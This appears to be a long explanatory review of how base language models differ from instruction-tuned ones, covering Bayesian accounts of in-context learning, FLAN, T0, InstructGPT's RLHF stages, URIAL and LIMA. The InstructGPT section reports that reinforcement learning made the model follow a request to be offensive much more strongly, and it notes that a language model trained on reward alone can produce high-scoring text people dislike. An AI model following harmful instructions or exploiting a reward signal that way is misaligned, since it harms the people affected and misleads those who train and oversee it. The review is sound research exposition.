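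One experiment shows that a tuned model is more than a base model with a better prompt. In it, a user's message said a coin toss would decide the Assistant's task. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences apparently influenced the tuned model's continuation even though the text was the user's.

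Other researchers have compared the internal features of base and tuned models and found some only in the tuned models, such as features related to refusals. In one study, features unique to the tuned model made up less than 1% of the total. Marks and colleagues expect that longer post-training could teach models more that does not come from pretraining, and they are unsure whether their theory would hold up as well in that case. These doubts matter less for base models, which have had no post-training.

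### Is prompting a form of Bayesian inference?

The worked examples used Bayes' rule, but they don't show that real models follow it. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proved that a perfect text predictor would do so in a simplified world. They wanted to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. Their formula has the same form as the one above, with a hidden "concept" in place of the document type:

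p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

One of their examples is a prompt that says Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and Marie Curie was. The shared concept is something like a short biography, in which a nationality often follows a name. Each example multiplies the weight of a wrong concept, relative to the right one, by

p(example | wrong concept) / p(example | right concept)

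If this ratio averages one half, ten examples reduce the relative weight of the wrong concept by a factor of about 1,000. An instruction is usually a single piece of evidence, while a few-shot prompt supplies many that support the same concept. This would explain why Webson and Pavlick found that, after 16 examples, it hardly mattered whether GPT-3's prompt contained a proper instruction or an irrelevant remark about soup stock.

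Joining examples together can also make the right concept harder to infer. Real biographies don't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every join between two examples is unlikely text and is evidence against the right concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the predictor's error falls to the lowest possible level as the number of examples grows, if each example provides more information about the concept than these joins remove. The proof also assumes that one of the concepts in the training data matches the task, every document comes from a hidden Markov model (a simple random process that moves between unseen states and emits a token at each step), and the predictor has learned the training distribution exactly.

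They then trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five such concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning failed when all the training documents came from a single concept, when the training text moved between tokens at random, and when the prompt used a concept absent from training. These failures are the best support for the account because they show that this kind of learning depends on a mixture of document types. They also show that a prompt can select among concepts the model has learned, but could not add a new one in this experiment.

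*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) cautions that the proof does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language. The paper adds that the proof does not imply that training a network amounts to Bayesian updating of its parameters, which is roughly what the strictest reading of the persona selection model would require. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats most of the earlier support as coming from toy settings and formulates a Bayesian account for large models.

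The most direct challenge comes from Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* They imagine a drug company that has results for 50 patients in a trial and asks a language model to predict the rest. The order of the patients carries no information. A Bayesian predictor should therefore give the same probabilities for patient 51 as for any later patient:

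p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

If a model's in-context learning is Bayesian, inventing some patients before predicting the next one should not change its predictions on average, because invented patients contain no new data. Statisticians call this the martingale property. Falck and colleagues tested it with simple artificial data on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The property held over short sequences, but the predictions drifted over longer ones. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

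This finding rules out the idea that a language model handles a list of data points as a statistician would. The document-type account could still be true, because order matters in most real documents. A list that starts with raw results may end with a summary, and a good predictor of documents should allow for that. But the finding is a reason to treat the weights in the worked examples as a rough description of what happens, not as quantities that a model calculates.

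Another weakness of the account is that one could invent a document afterwards to fit almost any odd output. It does little to explain, for instance, why GPT-3 preferred "yes" to "no" but "No" to "Yes" for the same pair of sentences.

### Format failures and ability failures

A rival explanation is simpler: early base models failed because the tasks were too hard for them. Both explanations can be true of the same output, since the chance of a right answer has two parts:

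p(right answer) = p(an answer follows | prompt) × p(it is right | an answer follows)

In a *format failure*, the prompt makes it unlikely that any answer follows. In an *ability failure*, answers follow but are wrong.

Suppose 90% of a model's explanations of the moon landing are good. With the invented figures from before, it gives a good explanation 17% of the time after the bare request and 73% of the time after the labels. Now suppose the task is to find the nth word of a sentence, and the model is right only 5% of the time when it attempts an answer. The same labels raise its score from 1% to 4%. The score rises about fourfold in both cases, so an improvement after a change of format doesn't show that format was the main problem. Researchers have to measure separately how often the model attempts the task and how often its attempts succeed.

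Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested whether six base models would answer 500 mathematics questions or just continue the text. They presented the questions either bare or inside a template, meaning fixed text around the question. Another model judged whether each output was an attempt to answer, regardless of whether the answer was right. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when a template introduced a conversation between a user and an assistant. Without a template, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, while the Qwen2.5 models answered every question.

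They also scored one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on five mathematics tests.

| Prompt for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 38.2 |
| Template from Qwen's own chat format | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 23.8 |
| Template with a user and an assistant | 0.0 |

Anyone who had tried only the last prompt would have concluded that the model couldn't do mathematics. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained it on questions joined directly to their answers, though they did not inspect the data. Under the document-type account, a bare question would then be strong evidence that an answer comes next.

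GPT-2's failure on the nth-word task is harder to interpret. It often repeats the prompt, which looks like a format failure, but repetition accounts for only about half of its outputs. A decisive test would show the model many sentences, each followed by a line such as "Word 4:" and the correct word, and then a new sentence with the word missing. If nearly every output is a single word from the sentence, the model is following the format, and accuracy among those outputs measures its ability. If that accuracy stays near the score for always answering "the", the model can't do the task in that form. The test should also include prompts for the first word in the same layout, because a model that finds the first word but not the ninth has understood the task and is failing to count.

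GPT-3's results on word puzzles include a likely case of each kind. Worked examples made it far better at removing stray characters from a word, which shows that it had an ability the bare instruction didn't bring out. Even with many examples, it almost never reversed a word's letters correctly, so it probably lacked that ability. This second conclusion is less certain, because another prompt might work however many have failed.

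Some changes of format also make the task easier. Andreas points out that a network does a fixed amount of computation per token, and that writing down intermediate steps is one way around this limit. A prompt that gets the model to number every word before answering might well fix the nth-word failure, because the model would only have to look up the word next to the right number. An ability failure is therefore a failure at a task in a particular form, usually one that requires an immediate answer.

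Tuned models are a useful check because training has largely solved the problem of getting them to answer at all. Marks and colleagues note that such models have still miscounted the Rs in "strawberry" and said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They attribute these mistakes to limits of the underlying model, much as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't write a character who does. Some errors fit neither kind. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out the correct sum and replied in the right format, but it began the reply with "No" before correcting itself. Marks and colleagues blame a strong habit of answering "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic.

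The same test applies to personas. If a base model doesn't answer like real Democrats when the prompt says "You are a Democrat", but does when the prompt is written as an interview with a Democrat, the instruction failed because of its format. If its answers are equally far from the group's whether the prompt is an interview, a biography or a survey form, the model probably never learned what the group thinks.

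## How did InstructGPT teach GPT-3 to follow instructions, and how much did it gain?

InstructGPT is GPT-3 after further training on example responses and rankings from about 40 paid contractors. OpenAI released an early version in January 2021 and published the full method in 2022. Between those releases, two research groups showed that a model can also learn to follow instructions from a cheaper source, public datasets that researchers already used to test language models.

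### FLAN and T0

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned LaMDA-PT, a Google base model with 137 billion parameters, and called the result FLAN, for Finetuned Language Net. They took 62 public datasets for tasks such as translation, sentiment analysis and question answering, and wrote ten instruction templates for each. One template might turn a translation entry into a request to translate "The dog runs." into French, with "Le chien court." as the response to learn. A few templates reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a review is positive.

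To test FLAN on types of tasks it had not been trained on, the researchers sorted the datasets into twelve groups by task type. They trained a separate model for each group they tested, leaving that group out of the training data. For example, the model tested on entailment, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, was trained without any entailment datasets. They also left out paraphrase datasets, because the two tasks are similar.

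With no worked examples in its prompts, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when GPT-3 also had none, and on 10 when GPT-3 had some. For these counts, Wei and colleagues used whichever template did best on separate development data. Comparing FLAN with LaMDA-PT is a better way to measure what tuning adds, because FLAN is LaMDA-PT with instruction tuning. LaMDA-PT could not make good use of plain instructions, so Wei and colleagues gave it the prompts from the GPT-3 paper instead. FLAN still did better on most datasets, so an unsuitable prompt format for the base model doesn't fully explain its advantage.

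FLAN improved little on LaMDA-PT where the task was already to continue a text. It beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven tasks that test common sense or the ability to tell what a pronoun refers to. Researchers usually present these tasks as an unfinished sentence or paragraph, which a base model can complete without instructions.

Wei and colleagues also checked whether the instructions mattered, or whether training on many tasks was enough. They trained one model on bare inputs and outputs, and another with only a label such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]" before each input. Both did much worse than FLAN on unseen tasks. The test was somewhat unfair to the first model, which had never seen an instruction. But they tested the second model with its familiar labels as well as with instructions, and it did worse than FLAN both ways.

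"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested instruction tuning on models of five sizes. Tuning clearly improved results on unseen tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened them for models with 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. The paper suggests that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may fill a small model's capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions in general.

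Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) got a different result with smaller models in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. Their model, T0, started from T5-LM, the 11-billion-parameter model that scored 25.7 in the *Self-Instruct* test. T5-LM had learned first to fill in missing pieces of text and then to predict the next token. For the instructions, the team invited other researchers to contribute prompts and encouraged them to be creative. In one prompt, the writer is an administrator of the question site Quora who wants to know whether two posts are duplicates that can be merged.

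T0's developers left four types of task out of training. On 11 datasets of those types, T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on nine, although GPT-3 is 16 times larger. T0's score on each dataset is the median over all prompts, whereas GPT-3's published scores come from a single prompt each. The developers also tried ten prompts on davinci for one entailment dataset and found the same sensitivity to wording as Webson and Pavlick. The prompt from the GPT-3 paper scored 58.8%, and the median for the other nine was 53.0%, close to chance.

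T0 did worse than GPT-3 on two datasets, both of which involve completing a text. On one of them, HellaSwag, removing the instruction from the prompt raised T0's median accuracy from 33.7% to 57.9%, so an instruction can lower accuracy even for a tuned model.

Instruction tuning also helped a 3-billion-parameter version of T0, well below the size at which it had hurt FLAN. Sanh and colleagues suggest that T5-LM's different pretraining and their own more varied prompts may explain this. The smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, also improved, though its test prompts were more like its training prompts than FLAN's were. The harm to small models therefore seems to come from FLAN's particular setup rather than from instruction tuning in general.

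### The contractors and their prompts

Users rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, so OpenAI had few to train on. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors, called labelers, to write the first ones. The labelers made up some tasks themselves, wrote some instructions with several worked examples, and based others on uses that people had described when applying for access to GPT-3. OpenAI trained a first model on this material, put it online, and collected the prompts that users typed into its test page. The researchers limited each user to about 200 prompts, removed personal information from the training data, and made sure that no user's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets.

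Labelers classed 45.6% of users' prompts as requests to generate text, 12.4% as open questions and 11.2% as brainstorming. Only 3.5% were classification tasks, which are common in research datasets.

| Training stage | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from users | Total | What labelers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | An example response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | A ranking of several responses |
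| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The number of prompts for supervised fine-tuning overstates the variety of tasks, because the researchers made several prompts from one instruction by pairing it with different sets of worked examples.

The researchers hired labelers through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged offensive text, ranked outputs and wrote responses to sensitive prompts, and the researchers chose people whose judgments were close to their own. Even so, the labelers agreed with each other on which response was better only about 73% of the time.

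### Supervised fine-tuning

In the first stage, the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce the labelers' responses. The responses were short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts labelers wrote and 88 for prompts from users.

The researchers trained the model on the data 16 times. After a single pass, the loss on held-out examples was getting worse, which usually means that a model has begun to memorize its training data. But further passes still improved people's ratings of the outputs. The next-token loss was a poor guide to which model people would like best, even when the text to predict was a good response.

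### The reward model

Next, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, most of them generated by models that had already had supervised fine-tuning. The researchers then trained the reward model, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters. They replaced its last layer so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and response instead of probabilities for the next token. Training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

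A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The reward model learns from each pair with this loss:

loss(θ) = −[1 / (K(K − 1)/2)] × E[log σ(rθ(x, yʷ) − rθ(x, yˡ))]

Here x is the prompt, yʷ is the response the labeler preferred, and yˡ is the other response. The reward model's score for a response is rθ, and θ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. E is an average over the labelers' comparisons. The fraction in front keeps a prompt with nine responses from counting for more than a prompt with four. The function σ turns any number z into a probability:

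σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The difference between two scores thus gives the probability that a labeler prefers the first response.

For the request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, a labeler prefers the response about people taking pictures on the moon to the one that lists four more requests. If the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.2, the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is σ(1.2 − 0.2) = 0.73, and the loss for this pair is −log 0.73 = 0.31. Swapping the scores would give a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31, while equal scores would give a loss of 0.69. Training reduces the loss by raising the preferred response's score relative to the other's.

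This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The researchers set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' own example responses averaged 0.

To test whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people, OpenAI split the labelers into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. The model predicted the choices of labelers it had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time, which is nearly as often as two labelers agree with each other.

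### Reinforcement learning

In the last stage, the language model writes a response to a user's prompt and the reward model scores it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes the response's tokens more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse. PPO also limits how much each update can change the model. The model wrote 256,000 responses during this stage, about eight for each prompt.

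It maximizes this objective:

objective(φ) = E₁[rθ(x, y) − β log(πRL(y | x) / πSFT(y | x))] + γ E₂[log πRL(t)]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| φ | The parameters of the language model in training |
| x, y | A user's prompt and the model's response to it |
| E₁ | Average over prompts and the responses the model currently writes |
| rθ(x, y) | The reward model's score, with θ now fixed |
| πRL(y &#124; x) | Probability that the model in training gives to response y |
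| πSFT(y &#124; x) | Probability that the supervised model gave to the same response |
| β | Weight of the penalty for moving away from the supervised model, set to 0.02 |
| t, E₂ | A text from GPT-3's pretraining data, and the average over such texts |
| γ | Weight of the pretraining text, set to 27.8 |

The term with β is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty is needed because the reward model only imitates the labelers, so a language model trained to maximize reward alone can end up writing text that scores highly but that people would not like. Suppose a response has 50 tokens, and the model in training gives each one a probability 22% higher than the supervised model did. The logarithm of the ratio for the whole response is then about 10. With β = 0.02, the penalty is 0.02 × 10 =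 0.2, which lowers a reward of 1.2 to 1.0. The researchers found that values of β around 0.01 to 0.02 gave the outputs that people rated highest, while both 0 and 2 gave poor ones.

The last term is the next-token loss from pretraining with its sign reversed, so maximizing it keeps the model good at predicting ordinary text. Ouyang and colleagues added it because PPO alone had made the model worse at several standard tests, a decline they call an "alignment tax". The table gives scores out of 100 for the largest models, tested with worked examples in the prompt.

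| Test | GPT-3 | PPO without pretraining text | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (questions that need counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Training on pretraining text reversed most of the declines in performance, but the DROP score without worked examples still fell from 27.5 to 15.2. Raising β, which keeps the model closer to an earlier model, to 100 times its usual value did not reverse the declines in the smallest model, so it could not replace training on pretraining text.

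The name InstructGPT usually refers to the model trained with all three terms. The last two stages together took little computation. Training the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations per second for a day), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's pretraining. OpenAI cites this small share to support its view that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

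### What the labelers preferred

The main test used prompts from users who had contributed nothing to the training data. Labelers compared the models' outputs and rated each output from 1 to 7. They preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, which has over 100 times as many parameters. The results for the largest InstructGPT, with 95% confidence intervals, were as follows.

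| InstructGPT (175 billion parameters) compared with | How often labelers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with the best prefix | 71 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on the T0 data | 79 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN data | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 after supervised fine-tuning on labelers' responses | 73.4 ± 2% |

The prefix was a few-shot prompt that the researchers put before each user's instruction to get GPT-3 to follow it. To find one, two of them, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted two prefixes. One of Almeida's won because its outputs got the highest score from the reward model. It raised the share of comparisons in which labelers preferred GPT-3's output from 15% to 29% without any training. A longer search might have found a better prefix.

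The FLAN and T0 comparisons use the same base model with different training data. The researchers tuned the full GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection and used the reward model to pick the best version. InstructGPT also had reinforcement learning, so the fairer comparison is with the model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. Against that model, the FLAN version won 29.8% of the time and the T0 version 26.8%. About 13,000 prompts with responses from labelers were more useful than a million examples from research datasets, at least for requests from OpenAI's users. Only about 18% of those requests were for classification or question answering.

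Labelers also marked whether an output attempted the right task and whether it obeyed explicit constraints, such as a limit of two paragraphs. InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 on both, but Ouyang and colleagues published these ratings only as charts, without exact values. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, such as summaries, InstructGPT made something up in 21% of outputs, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

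In one printed output, InstructGPT was asked in French for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece and wrote it in French, although over 96% of its training data was in English. A similar request in Swedish produced a story mostly in English. In response to the request for a shopping list, InstructGPT began with the missing baking step, as GPT-3 had, but then wrote the list.

InstructGPT also made mistakes that may come from its training. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspect it hedged because they told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims. It also did worse when an instruction combined several conditions, such as a request to list ten films from the 1930s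 set in France.

### How much each stage added

Labelers rated the models trained with PPO highest, then the supervised model, then GPT-3 with the prefix, and plain GPT-3 lowest. Adding pretraining text during PPO training made little difference to labelers' preferences.

InstructGPT won about as often against the prefixed GPT-3 (71% of comparisons) as against the supervised model (73.4%), even though labelers rated the supervised model higher than the prefixed GPT-3. The win rates therefore don't show how much each training step contributed, and it is safer to use these results only to rank the models.

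Other measures show that the stages changed different things. OpenAI published the following figures with its announcement, combining models of all three sizes.

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with made-up information | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Outputs suitable for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

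The announcement gives a rate of 17.2% for made-up information, lower than the paper's 21%, and OpenAI does not explain the difference. On either figure, supervised fine-tuning produced the whole reduction, and reinforcement learning then reversed part of it. The supervised model may have made up less because it had learned from very short responses, which have less room for invention. The improvement on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, came entirely from reinforcement learning.

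A toxicity test shows how strongly each model reacted to an instruction. The researchers gave the models 5,000 sentence openings to complete, alone, after a request to be polite and respectful, or after a request to be as biased and offensive as possible. An automatic classifier scored the completions for toxicity from 0 to 1 (most toxic). These are the average scores for the largest models.

| Instruction before the sentence | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
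|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 |

With no instruction, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3. The gap in toxicity between the respectful and offensive instructions was 0.05 for GPT-3, 0.06 for the supervised model and 0.20 for InstructGPT. Nearly all of the added response to instructions on this task therefore came from reinforcement learning, which made the model less toxic when told to be respectful and more toxic when told to be offensive. Ouyang and colleagues say that following harmful instructions is perhaps the greatest limitation of their models. Supervised fine-tuning may have done more for other kinds of instructions.

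### Did the test favor InstructGPT?

The test prompts came from users of an earlier InstructGPT, so they were mostly plain instructions. GPT-3 users had learned to write prompts differently. They might write "Baby name ideas for a boy:" and the first two names, or put a text before the words "I summarized the above as:". The 85% could therefore partly reflect prompts that no experienced GPT-3 user would have written.

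Ouyang and colleagues recognized this problem and repeated the comparison on prompts that users had sent to GPT-3, leaving out the prefix because these prompts were already in a form that suited GPT-3. The results did not change significantly, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse than before. This result is the best evidence that the gain came from more than format. InstructGPT had not lost the ability to continue a text, perhaps because labelers had marked about 18% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning as "continuation style".

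Another worry is that the people judging the outputs had also produced the training data. The researchers hired a second set of labelers who had produced none of it and had not taken the screening test. The new labelers preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original ones did.

Neither check shows that the users themselves would have agreed. Labelers had to guess from the prompt alone what a user wanted, and they judged the results by OpenAI's written guidelines. Those guidelines also changed, so labelers put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests.

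### What the study did not measure

The study did not test demographic personas, for example by asking InstructGPT to answer as a Democrat or a retired teacher and comparing its answers with those of real people. Labelers tagged only 0.9% of the prompts for supervised fine-tuning as "identity dependent". The training data did contain characters, and the paper's sample prompts, which the researchers invented to resemble real ones, include a sarcastic chatbot called Marv, an enlightened Buddha and a very serious professor. But a labeler can judge whether Marv is sarcastic enough without knowing how any real group thinks. A high win rate therefore shows that InstructGPT follows instructions, but does not show that it describes a group accurately when told to speak for it.

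The training also fitted GPT-3 to the preferences of a particular group of labelers. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Usually only one labeler judged each comparison, so the data rarely recorded disagreement. The researchers' guidelines shaped these judgments, and the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, OpenAI chose these customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, so the group leaned towards people in OpenAI's networks. Ouyang and colleagues don't claim that these were the right people to decide, and they suggest that future models could take on the preferences of different groups through prompts or further training. Researchers have since used matched pairs to test how the training affects a model's answers on behalf of such groups.

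The results also don't carry over exactly to the engines that other researchers used. According to OpenAI, the InstructGPT models it sold in January 2022 were trained on the same human feedback data but with a slightly different method. One of the tuned engines, text-davinci-002, was trained without reinforcement learning, the stage that made the model in the toxicity test respond much more strongly to instructions.

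### How the recipe has changed

Developers in 2025 and 2026 still usually start with supervised fine-tuning, but they have changed much of what follows. Many train on preferences without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization, they apply the pairwise loss to the language model itself, scoring each response by how much more likely it is under the model being trained than under the starting model. The Allen Institute for AI used this method for Tülu 3, then added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Developers also now use other language models to produce many of the example responses and comparisons that OpenAI paid people for.

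Reinforcement learning has grown from a brief last step into a major part of training, especially for models that reason at length before they answer. In 2025, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, using problems with checkable answers and no supervised fine-tuning. A base model and its tuned version can therefore differ much more today than GPT-3 and InstructGPT did, and in ways unrelated to following instructions.

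## How much instruction following does a base model already have?

OpenAI claims that tuning "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone. It bases this claim on how little training the tuning took, which was less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

A small training budget limits how much a model can learn, but it doesn't show what the model could already do. Better evidence comes from experiments that get a base model to follow instructions with no further training, or with training that contains no instructions. Most of these experiments use models newer than GPT-3, which may have already seen instructions paired with responses, since developers now often include them in pretraining.

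### Fourteen conversations

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used a prompt containing fourteen sample conversations to turn base models into crude assistants. The models were Anthropic's and had between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. The prompt was 4,600 words long, and the assistant in it was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without much planning, before any of their tests existed.

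One test used about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse response. For a question q and a response a, the researchers calculated

I(a, q) = log[P(a | q) / P(a)]

which measures how much the question raises the probability of the response. Dividing by P(a) keeps a long response from losing merely because every extra token makes it less probable. The model passed if the better response had the higher value. The prompt raised accuracy and made it improve faster with model size.

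None of the fourteen conversations in the prompt showed the assistant refusing a harmful request, yet the prompt also improved scores on the questions about harm. The models had therefore probably learned in pretraining that someone who talks like this assistant also tends to avoid doing harm.

Small models gained less from the prompt. On two programming tests, it lowered their scores but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

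People also compared the models' replies about 6,000 times, and a prompt with one conversation seemed to work less well than one with all fourteen. Askell and colleagues left out models with no prompt because those models would probably not have kept to the conversation format or stopped at the end of a reply. The comparisons also included no model tuned on human feedback, so they don't show how much of the gap between a base model and a tuned assistant the prompt closed.

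### How often tuning changes the next token

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared a base model with its tuned version token by token. They gave 1,000 instructions to the tuned model, Llama-2-7B-chat, and had it always write its most likely token. At every position, they gave the same preceding text to the base model, Llama-2-7B, and noted how it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen.

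The base model's top choice matched the tuned model's token at 77.7% of positions, and the tuned model's token was among the base model's top three choices at 92.2%. Most of the remaining tokens were stylistic words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or words that begin a refusal. In an answer about the smallest dog breed, "Chihuahua" and the facts about its size were already the base model's top choices. Two other pairs of base and tuned models, in which the tuned models had only had supervised fine-tuning, gave similar results.

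These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. At each position, the base model was given everything the tuned model had written so far. After "Thank you for asking! The", the most likely continuation is the rest of an answer. The base model's main difficulty is at the start, where it may write another question instead. Lin and colleagues found that the two models differed most in the first few tokens. In a 200-token response, about 16 tokens would fall outside the base model's top three predictions, and just one of these near the beginning can determine whether any answer follows.

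### The URIAL prompt

Lin and colleagues then tried to supply the missing style through a prompt, which they called URIAL. It contains a general description of a helpful and honest assistant, along with three questions and carefully written answers, 1,011 tokens in all. Each answer starts by engaging with the question, often lists numbered points, and ends with a friendly summary. One question is how best to torture a friend who stole money, and its answer comforts the user, explains the ethical problem, and suggests other steps.

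GPT-4 scored the outputs from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and ChatGPT scored safety.

| Model and prompt | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, instruction in a simple template | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7B, plain examples | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat (tuned) | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
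| Mistral-7B, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct (tuned) | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.44 |

Plain examples of instructions and answers improved Llama-2-7B only a little, while the restyled ones brought it close to the tuned model. The scores depend partly on the style that URIAL demonstrates, so they may overstate how much more useful the answers became. But some differences were in content. When asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly gave the new name, whereas the tuned version said Facebook had not changed it.

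*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on more models. It used MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 scores the answers to each question and its follow-up from 1 to 10.

| Model family | Base model with URIAL | Official tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
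| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.13 | 8.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | 6.50 | 8.99 |

The prompt nearly matched tuning for the first two models, which Lin and colleagues had also tested, but fell well short for the newer ones. Much of the gap comes from follow-up questions. On first questions, the GPT-4 base model scored 7.96 against 8.96 for the tuned GPT-4, but on follow-ups it scored 5.04 against 9.03. URIAL's examples each contain one question and one answer, so the prompt doesn't show how to handle a follow-up. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two questions each, Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-ups rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

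Scores on the first question rose with the first 10 to 30 examples in the prompt, then leveled off. When there were few examples, training on them worked about as well as putting them in the prompt. But training kept improving results with up to 4,000 examples, and it led to much better answers to follow-up questions, even though the training examples contained no follow-ups.

The most informative test took the three URIAL examples apart. The scores below are for first questions.

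| Contents of the three examples | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each question with another question's answer | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Prompts with only the answers worked almost as well as prompts with the complete examples. The prompt evidently had to show only what kind of text to write, not how an answer relates to its question. Prompts with only the questions lowered the scores, perhaps because they made the text look more like a list of questions.

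### A thousand examples

Training on very little data is another way to test the unlocking claim. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompt-response pairs, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the pairs from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from a collection of research tasks.

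"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" proposed the *Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples in a consistent style should be enough to tune a model.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The result against text-davinci-003 is weak evidence about the effect of tuning, because the two models started from different base models. Alpaca 65B is a fairer comparison, because it was tuned from the same LLaMA model as LIMA, using 52,000 examples. Crowd workers still tended to prefer LIMA's responses.

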